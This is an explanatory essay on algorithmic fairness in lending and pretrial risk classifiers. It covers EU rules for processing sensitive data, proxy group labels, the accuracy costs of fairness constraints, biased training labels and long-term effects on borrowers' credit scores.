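The European Union has moved towards allowing more use of sensitive data. Its AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. It took effect on 27 July 2026,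 according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

The law firm Cuatrecasas summarizes the conditions of the new Article 4a in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An organization may process sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymized data would be inadequate for the purpose, and it must secure the data, limit their reuse, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions suit training-only methods much better than group thresholds, since a lender with a separate threshold for each ethnic group would need every new applicant's ethnicity indefinitely. The equality directives still determine whether the resulting classifier discriminates, because Article 4a covers only whether an organization may process the data.

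### When nobody recorded the attribute

Training-only methods still need the protected attribute for the training records, and many organizations never collected it. The theorem of Pedreschi and colleagues can sometimes establish discrimination from census figures, but a constraint needs each person's value of z. The usual substitute is a proxy guessed from features such as surname and address.

Errors in the proxy first distort measurement. Suppose a proxy misclassifies 20 percent of each group among the 200 applicants, independently of the lender's decisions. The true approval rates are 62 and 28 percent, but the rates measured with the proxy are 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 28 = 55.2 percent and 34.8 percent. The measured gap is therefore about 20 points instead of 34, and the measured approval ratio is 0.63 instead of 0.45.

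If the errors stayed unrelated to the decisions, closing the apparent gap would also close the real one. But a classifier trained to equalize the proxy groups tends to favour people who look like group 2, and the proxy's mistakes are precisely the people who look like the other group. The result might be:

| | Proxy says group 1 | Proxy says group 2 | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 41 of 80 approved | 15 of 20 approved | 56% |
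| Group 2 | 4 of 20 approved | 30 of 80 approved | 34% |
| Rate by proxy | 45% | 45% | |

The lender would report perfect parity with a real gap of 22 points.

In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (April 2026), Lin and Booth went further and trained classifiers without knowing anyone's true protected attribute. They assume that some features follow a different distribution in each hidden group. They use expectation maximization, which Calders and Verwer used for hidden labels, to estimate those distributions and each person's probability of belonging to each group. They then subtract from every feature the part that estimated membership predicts, and train a logistic regression with a penalty on the association between its scores and estimated membership.

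The estimates are good only if the groups are far apart. By Lin and Booth's formula, one feature with a bell-shaped distribution identifies two equally common groups with 95 percent accuracy if their averages differ by 3.3 standard deviations, and with 69 percent accuracy if they differ by one. A single yes-or-no feature can't identify the groups, because many different pairs of groups would produce the same data. The method also doesn't ensure that the clusters it finds correspond to sex or race. On Census Income, it used age, marital status and relationship, and could as easily have separated married people from single ones. Its AUC was 0.70 for sex in Census Income, 0.62 for race in COMPAS, and 0.57 for sex in a file of heart patients.

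Even so, the reported results are close to those of a classifier constrained with the true attribute. The error-rate gap here is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and both gaps are in percentage points:

| | Accuracy | Error-rate gap | Decision-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Census Income** | | | |
| No constraint | 85.6% | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| True attribute | 84.5% | 4.0 | 5.8 |
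| Estimated attribute | 83.7% | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| **COMPAS** | | | |
| No constraint | 68.1% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| True attribute | 67.4% | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Estimated attribute | 67.8% | 13.0 | 13.2 |

The last column compares the methods unfairly, because Lin and Booth substitute a measure based on estimated groups for their own method. A small gap between estimated groups can hide a larger one between real groups, as in the proxy example, and they warn that estimation errors may limit the protection people receive. They also describe the Census Income gap as near zero, although it fell by only about a third. Accuracy on that file varied by about four points between random splits, which is more than the average loss in accuracy.

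The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the strongest predictor of the outcome reveals group membership. In one simulation where it did, the error rate ranged from about 10 to 30 percent as the penalty increased. When the strongest predictor was unrelated to group, the error rate stayed between 18 and 25 percent. A lender can measure this loss from its own records, but to find out whether the real gap between groups has narrowed, it has to learn the true group of at least a sample of applicants.

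## How much accuracy fairness constraints cost

In the experiments so far, fairness constraints lowered accuracy by anywhere from less than one to more than twenty percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the data and some from the algorithms, because a solver that stops at a poor solution loses more accuracy than the constraint requires. To separate the two, it helps to ask how accurate a classifier could be if the lender knew everyone's true probability of repaying.

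### Why a constraint that changes decisions lowers accuracy

Let p again be a person's true probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows about them, including their group. Approving that person instead of refusing adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. This is positive whenever p is above ½, so the most accurate classifier applies the same threshold to both groups. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold moves away from ½, but by the same amount for both groups. Cruz and Hardt prove that the same holds for estimated scores, as long as they are calibrated within each group.

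By the same formula, reversing this rule's decision about a person who has probability p of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is 0.02 for someone with a 51 percent chance of repaying and 0.9 for someone with a 95 percent chance. A constraint doesn't reduce expected accuracy if the single threshold already satisfies it. Otherwise the lender has to reverse some decisions, and every reversal lowers expected accuracy unless p is exactly ½.

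The constraint can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the extremes, a single high threshold will usually select more people from that group.

This argument assumes that the lender starts with the best possible classifier and that the labels are right. A real classifier makes avoidable mistakes, and a constraint may happen to correct some of them.

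### The best rule under a constraint

When a constraint does require changes, the best rule still ranks people by p within each group but uses a different threshold for each group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved this for equal decision rates and for equal false positive rates. For decision rates, the reasoning is the same as in Lipton and colleagues' theorem.

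The proof for false positive rates works by exchange. Suppose a court detains some low-risk defendants and releases higher-risk ones from the same group. It could release some of the low-risk defendants and detain enough of the higher-risk ones to keep the number of detainees who would not have offended the same, which leaves the false positive rate unchanged. Because a smaller share of the higher-risk defendants would not have offended, the court would detain more people in total, and so more people who would have offended.

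Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extended the analysis to constraints that allow some remaining gap. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, gave explicit formulas for the thresholds, which also appear in a 2024 version by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban. A number t sets the strength of the adjustment, and t = 0 gives the ordinary threshold of ½. In the table, w is a group's share of all applicants, q is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay, and d is the share who belong to it and would default:

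| Constraint | Threshold for group 1 | Threshold for group 2 | 200 applicants, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decision rates | ½ + t/(2w₁) | ½ − t/(2w₂) | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity | q₁/(2q₁ − t) | q₂/(2q₂ + t) | 0.60 and 0.38 |
| Equal false positive rates | (d₁ + t)/(2d₁ + t) | (d₂ − t)/(2d₂ − t) | 0.60 and 0.42 |

The lender uses the t closest to zero that brings the gap within the limit. A larger adjustment would only add errors.

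The first row shows why most of the adjustment falls on small groups, as it did on the favoured group in the Bank experiment. If group 1 makes up 90 percent of applicants and group 2 the other 10 percent, group 2's threshold moves nine times as far as group 1's, because each reversed decision changes the smaller group's rate more.

If the lender can't use group membership, the threshold depends on how strongly a person's features suggest each group. Menon and Williamson derived the rule for decision rates that Song and colleagues later used to test the covariance constraint. For equal opportunity, the lender approves a person with features x when

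P(would repay | x) × {1 − (λ/π) [P(group 1 | x, would repay) − g]} > ½

Here π is the overall base rate, g is group 1's share of the people who would repay, and λ is the weight placed on the gap. For the 200 applicants, π is 0.45 and g is 2/3. If λ is 0.18, an applicant with a 90 percent chance of being in group 1, given that they repay, needs a repayment probability above 0.55, while one with a 20 percent chance needs a probability above 0.42.

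Menon and Williamson turned this kind of rule into a simple method. They trained one logistic regression to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combined the two scores. The designer can change λ without retraining either model. They tested the method on German Credit, with people over 25 as one group and errors on good and bad borrowers counted equally. It was generally competitive with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint and made fewer errors when the fairness requirement was strict.

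### What determines the size of the loss

Menon and Williamson also showed that the loss depends on how many people must get a different decision and how far they are from the ordinary threshold. For accuracy, the loss is the average of |2p − 1| over these people, multiplied by their share of the population, where p is a person's probability of a positive outcome.

Suppose that the lender's information about the 200 applicants is imperfect. The probabilities in group 1 are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, and those in group 2 from 0 to 0.6, so the base rates are still 60 and 30 percent. The best thresholds for equalizing decision rates give these results:

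| Thresholds | Decision rates | Gap | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 and 0.500 | 67% and 17% | 50 points | 69.2% |
| 0.575 and 0.425 | 54% and 29% | 25 points | 68.2% |
| 0.650 and 0.350 | 42% and 42% | 0 points | 65.4% |

Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, and closing the second half lowers it by another 2.8. The first people whose decisions change have probabilities near ½, so the lender was almost guessing about them. Later changes affect people about whom it was more certain. Menon and Williamson, as well as Zeng and colleagues, prove more generally that each further reduction of equal size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This result applies to differences between rates but not to ratios such as the one in the 80 percent rule.

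A perfect classifier would lose 15 points, four times as much, because it has no borderline cases and every changed decision is certain to be wrong. Equalizing decision rates can therefore reduce accuracy more when predictions are better.

The loss also depends on whether the same features predict both the label and the group. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with people spread evenly along one feature from −1 to 1. Everyone above 0 has a positive label, and everyone above a second cutoff belongs to group 1. If that cutoff is also 0, group and label coincide, and equalizing decision rates reduces the best possible accuracy from 100 to 50 percent. If it is 0.5, group 1 contains a quarter of the population, and everyone in it has a positive label, as does a third of the other group. Refusing two-thirds of group 1 then equalizes the rates and reduces accuracy only to 83 percent.

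### Public safety in Broward County

Accuracy treats all errors alike, but in pretrial detention the loss may be a violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this cost for 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They trained a logistic regression to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race, and then found the best thresholds under three constraints. Each rule detained 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS classified as medium or high risk. The results are averages over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test sets:

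| Constraint | Detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here describes defendants who would have been released under a single threshold. Equalizing detention rates would mean detaining 51 such people per 1,000 defendants and releasing 51 higher-risk people in their place.

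The single threshold detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

The increases are relative to the crime that would occur anyway. If 80 of the 700 people released would have been arrested for violence, a 9 percent increase would mean about seven more arrests. The baseline is an algorithm that follows its risk estimates exactly, not judges, who might do worse than any of these rules. The estimates are based on arrest records, so they reflect any bias in whom the police arrest.

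### When a constraint raises accuracy

A classifier that fits biased training labels well may predict the true labels poorly, and a fairness constraint can make it more accurate. Blum and Stangl, in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), proved that under certain conditions, among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, the one that is most accurate on that data is also the most accurate classifier on the true data.

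Suppose there are two identical groups of 100 loan applicants. In each group, 45 of the 50 people with steady jobs would repay, as would 5 of the 50 without. But the records wrongly list 60 percent of group 2's good borrowers as bad, whether or not they have steady jobs. Only 18 of the group's 50 people with steady jobs then appear to be good borrowers, so a classifier trained on the records will refuse the whole group.

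Now suppose the lender requires equal opportunity, measured on the same faulty records. Approving everyone with a steady job gives a recorded true positive rate of 45/50 in group 1 and 18/20 in group 2, which are both 0.9. This is also the constrained rule with the fewest recorded errors:

| | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 78% | 90% |

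A lender that checked the result against its own records would conclude that the fairness constraint had lowered accuracy by 7 points, when it had actually raised accuracy by 20.

The method works because mislabelling good borrowers at random removes the same share of those the classifier approves as of those it refuses, which leaves the true positive rate unchanged. The false positive rate does change. On the faulty records, the correct rule appears to approve 10 percent of the bad borrowers in group 1 and 40 percent in group 2, so equalized odds would exclude it. Decision-rate parity happens to work here, but it can fail if the good borrowers are missing from the file instead of mislabelled. People with steady jobs would then make up 23 of group 2's remaining 70 records, and a rule that approved them would have unequal decision rates.

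Blum and Stangl's guarantee assumes that the correct classifier itself satisfies equal opportunity, the errors do not depend on features such as employment, the labels are not too noisy, and the group with reliable labels is large enough. In the example, if group 1 made up less than about a quarter of applicants, the constrained rule with the fewest recorded errors would refuse everyone. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to a more general kind of noise and gives the exact conditions under which equal opportunity and decision-rate parity recover the correct classifier.

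Wick, Panda and Tristan tested the idea in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using simulations with varying types and amounts of bias. They criticized researchers for citing biased labels as a reason to use fairness methods and then measuring accuracy against those same labels. When they accounted for the bias in their evaluation, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared. However, their experiments used only synthetic data, and in the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer objected that their proposed training method assumes access to unlabelled data that is already fair. *How to Be Fair?* explains their results mathematically but identifies cases in which minimizing a measure of unfairness does not produce the fairest outcome.

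Despite these results, the accuracy losses in ordinary benchmarks may still be real. A lender can't tell from biased records alone whether group 2 repays less often or whether the records are wrong. To find out, it needs better evidence about at least some people, which it could get by lending to a random sample of those it would normally refuse and seeing who repays.

### Problems with the older comparisons

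Most published estimates of the accuracy lost to fairness constraints come from a few small datasets. In 2019 Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared fairness methods on several of these benchmarks and found that the results were sensitive to how they split the data into training and test sets. A one-point difference between two methods may therefore be weak evidence of which is better, especially if the researchers used only one split. In 2023 Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on five standard datasets. The methods significantly reduced predictive performance in 53 percent of cases and significantly improved fairness in 46 percent.

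Census Income, the most popular of these datasets, has a further problem in its income cutoff of $50,000. In 2021 Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues reconstructed the dataset from the original census records and criticized this cutoff. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Few members of either group earned more than that, so a classifier can be right about most of them by predicting a low income for everyone. Ding and colleagues also found that moving the cutoff changed how much fairness methods reduced accuracy.

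A rare positive label also limits the measured loss in accuracy. Predicting the same class for everyone satisfies both decision-rate parity and equalized odds, so the best classifier under either constraint is at least that accurate. In Zafar and colleagues' Census Income experiment, ordinary logistic regression was 9.4 percentage points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, so neither constraint had to reduce accuracy by more than 9.4 points. On the Bank data, the limit was 2.4 points.

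The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint would be more informative as a share of the classifier's improvement over a constant prediction. A loss of two percentage points removes about a fifth of that improvement on Census Income and most of it on the Bank data.

### Small losses in public policy

In 2021 Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported negligible losses of accuracy in real policy problems, including housing inspections, mental health care for people who had been in jail, and support for students at risk of dropping out. The organizations involved could help only a limited number of people, so the researchers measured accuracy by how many of those selected needed help. They chose a separate cutoff for each group to make the groups' true positive rates similar, which greatly reduced disparities and had little effect on accuracy.

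In theory, a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy only slightly when the number of places is fixed. Changing the cutoffs replaces some people just above the line with others just below it, which makes little difference if many people have similar scores near the line. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues fixed the number of people detained and still estimated substantial increases in violent crime, so a fixed number doesn't guarantee a small loss. The loss depends on how far the cutoffs have to move and how quickly risk changes as they move.

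### Unprocessing and the comparison of 11,000 models

In a 2024 conference paper, Cruz and Hardt argued that two common mistakes had distorted comparisons between fairness methods. One is comparing methods that reach different levels of fairness. Researchers usually set group thresholds to eliminate the gap between groups, while the competing training methods left part of it. In the 2017 COMPAS experiment, for example, Zafar and colleagues' constraints gave higher accuracy than Hardt and colleagues' thresholds but left an 11-point gap in false negative rates.

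The other mistake is comparing methods that start from different models. If one team adds a constraint to a powerful model and another adjusts the thresholds of a weak one, the first may get better results even if the constraint is a poor way to achieve fairness.

Cruz and Hardt use unprocessing to compare the methods on equal terms. Unprocessing takes the scores of a model trained with a fairness constraint and chooses the threshold for each group that maximizes accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate a classifier based on those scores could be without the constraint.

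Suppose, with invented figures, that model A is 80 percent accurate and that choosing thresholds that remove the gap reduces this to 76 percent. Model B, trained with a constraint, is 79 percent accurate with a gap of 5 points. This doesn't show that B's method is better, because B may have had better scores than A from the start. That would be the case if unprocessing B gave a classifier that is 82 percent accurate. The fair test is to take B's scores, choose the best thresholds that allow a gap of 5 points, and see whether the result is at least 79 percent accurate.

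Cruz and Hardt ran this kind of test on five datasets that Ding and colleagues had prepared from the American Community Survey as replacements for Census Income. The datasets each have 0.6 to 2.3 million records and cover income, employment, health insurance, commuting and changes of address. On each dataset, they trained 1,000 models, using four ordinary learning algorithms alone and in combination with five fairness methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and Zemel and colleagues' learned representations. They unprocessed every model, picked the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes. They then compared the results with all 1,000 original models on a separate test set.

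At every level of fairness, models with adjusted thresholds were at least as accurate as every other model, within statistical uncertainty. The result held with both two and four racial groups and on a smaller medical survey, across 11,000 models in total. Choosing the thresholds in post-processing usually took a few seconds, while the reduction took at least ten times as long as training an ordinary model. Learned representations could produce very fair classifiers, but these were much less accurate.

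Fairness methods can still be useful during training. On three of the five datasets, the model with the best unprocessed accuracy had been trained with a fairness method. Some of these models also had higher test accuracy than ordinary ones before any adjustment. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have helped, and mention other research in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy labels. They conclude that any such advantage lies in better scores, to which thresholds can then be applied.

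Cruz and Hardt's study compares methods with each other and does not show that fairness constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. It examined only equalized odds. Group thresholds require knowing each person's group when making the decision. The results on the medical survey were much less certain because it had only 49,075 records. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because those datasets are flawed, so the study does not directly re-examine many of the older results. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample still shows that thresholds can fail when a model's scores are poor.

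### Newer evidence on thresholds

More recent theory helps explain why the other methods could at best tie. Zeng and colleagues show that editing the data, changing the training loss or adjusting the thresholds can produce the same optimal rule. In the earlier example, equal decision rates required thresholds of 0.65 for group 1 and 0.35 for group 2. The lender could get the same decisions by weighting the training data and then approving everyone with a score above ½. In group 1, good borrowers would get a weight of 0.35 and defaulters 0.65, and in group 2 the weights would be reversed. Kamiran and Calders's simpler weights do not generally produce the best rule.

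Zeng and colleagues report that their methods performed at least as well as existing ones in experiments, and that their resampling method was more accurate than earlier data-editing methods when the permitted gap was small. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) extends the optimal rules to several protected attributes at once.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a single-author study of ThresholdOptimizer from September 2026, reported less favourable results for thresholds in practice. The gap in decision rates shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points.

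Fourteen cases are too few to support a firm rule. If the program were equally likely to help or harm, it would help in at least 9 of 14 independent cases about 21 percent of the time. These cases are also not independent, since five of them use the same law-school data. Counting that data once leaves 6 successes in 11 cases or 7 in 12.

Most of the failures also came from how the study measured disparity or chose thresholds. Four of the five failures with large gaps disappeared when the author left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, which raised the number of successes to 13 of 14. In the fifth, the gap for a model that predicted students' results grew from 24 to 36 points because the author had chosen the thresholds on records the model had almost memorized. When the author chose them on separate records, the gap fell to less than one point.

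The failures with small gaps are more robust but less serious. In one, the gap rose from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two came from a single dataset of agricultural loans, in which the groups were types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. The larger final gap in those two was 3.1 points. These small-gap failures show that adjusting an almost fair model can slightly increase disparity, which is a good reason to check whether a constraint is necessary.

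The study's accuracy figures are hard to interpret because they combine the effect of the fairness constraint with that of a different goal. ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, while the original models used ordinary thresholds. On the law-school data, one model lost 15.9 points of accuracy and another only 1.0, although their gaps shrank by nearly the same proportion. In the Lending Club data, one model went from predicting default for under 4 percent of borrowers to predicting it for about 40 percent in every income group, twice the actual rate. Unprocessing the models with balanced accuracy as the goal would have separated the two effects.

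### Effects on borrowers over time

All these costs fall on the lender or the public at the time of the decision. A constraint can also harm the group it is supposed to help, if many of the additional loans end in default. In 2018 Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which models how a lending rule changes a group's average credit score. In the model, borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default.

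In simulations based on the FICO data that Hardt and colleagues had used, they assumed that repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or two-thirds. Applied to the 100 people in group 2 of the 200-applicant example, these figures give the following results:

| Rule for group 2 | Loans repaid | Loans in default | Change in average score |
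|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 21 | 7 | +5 |
| Equal opportunity, with a lower threshold | 27 | 14 | −1 |
| Equal decision rates, with refusals reversed at random | 25 | 37 | −36 |

Both constraints increase the number of good borrowers who get loans, but group 2's average score falls. The lender could instead satisfy equal opportunity by refusing more people in group 1, which would leave group 2's scores as they were under the original rule.

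Liu and colleagues found that decision-rate parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A constraint helps if the lender had been refusing many people who were likely to repay. Such refusals are more likely when the lender systematically underestimates the group, so biased data strengthens the case for a constraint here too. In their model, a lender that maximizes profit does not lower the average score if it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

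The model covers only one round of lending and measures welfare by credit scores alone. A loan that pays for training or medical treatment may be worth having even at a high risk of default, and a default may do harm that a credit score doesn't record. A lender that lowers its threshold for one group can check part of this by tracking the additional borrowers separately. They will usually repay at a lower rate than the group's other borrowers, because the lender had judged them worse risks.
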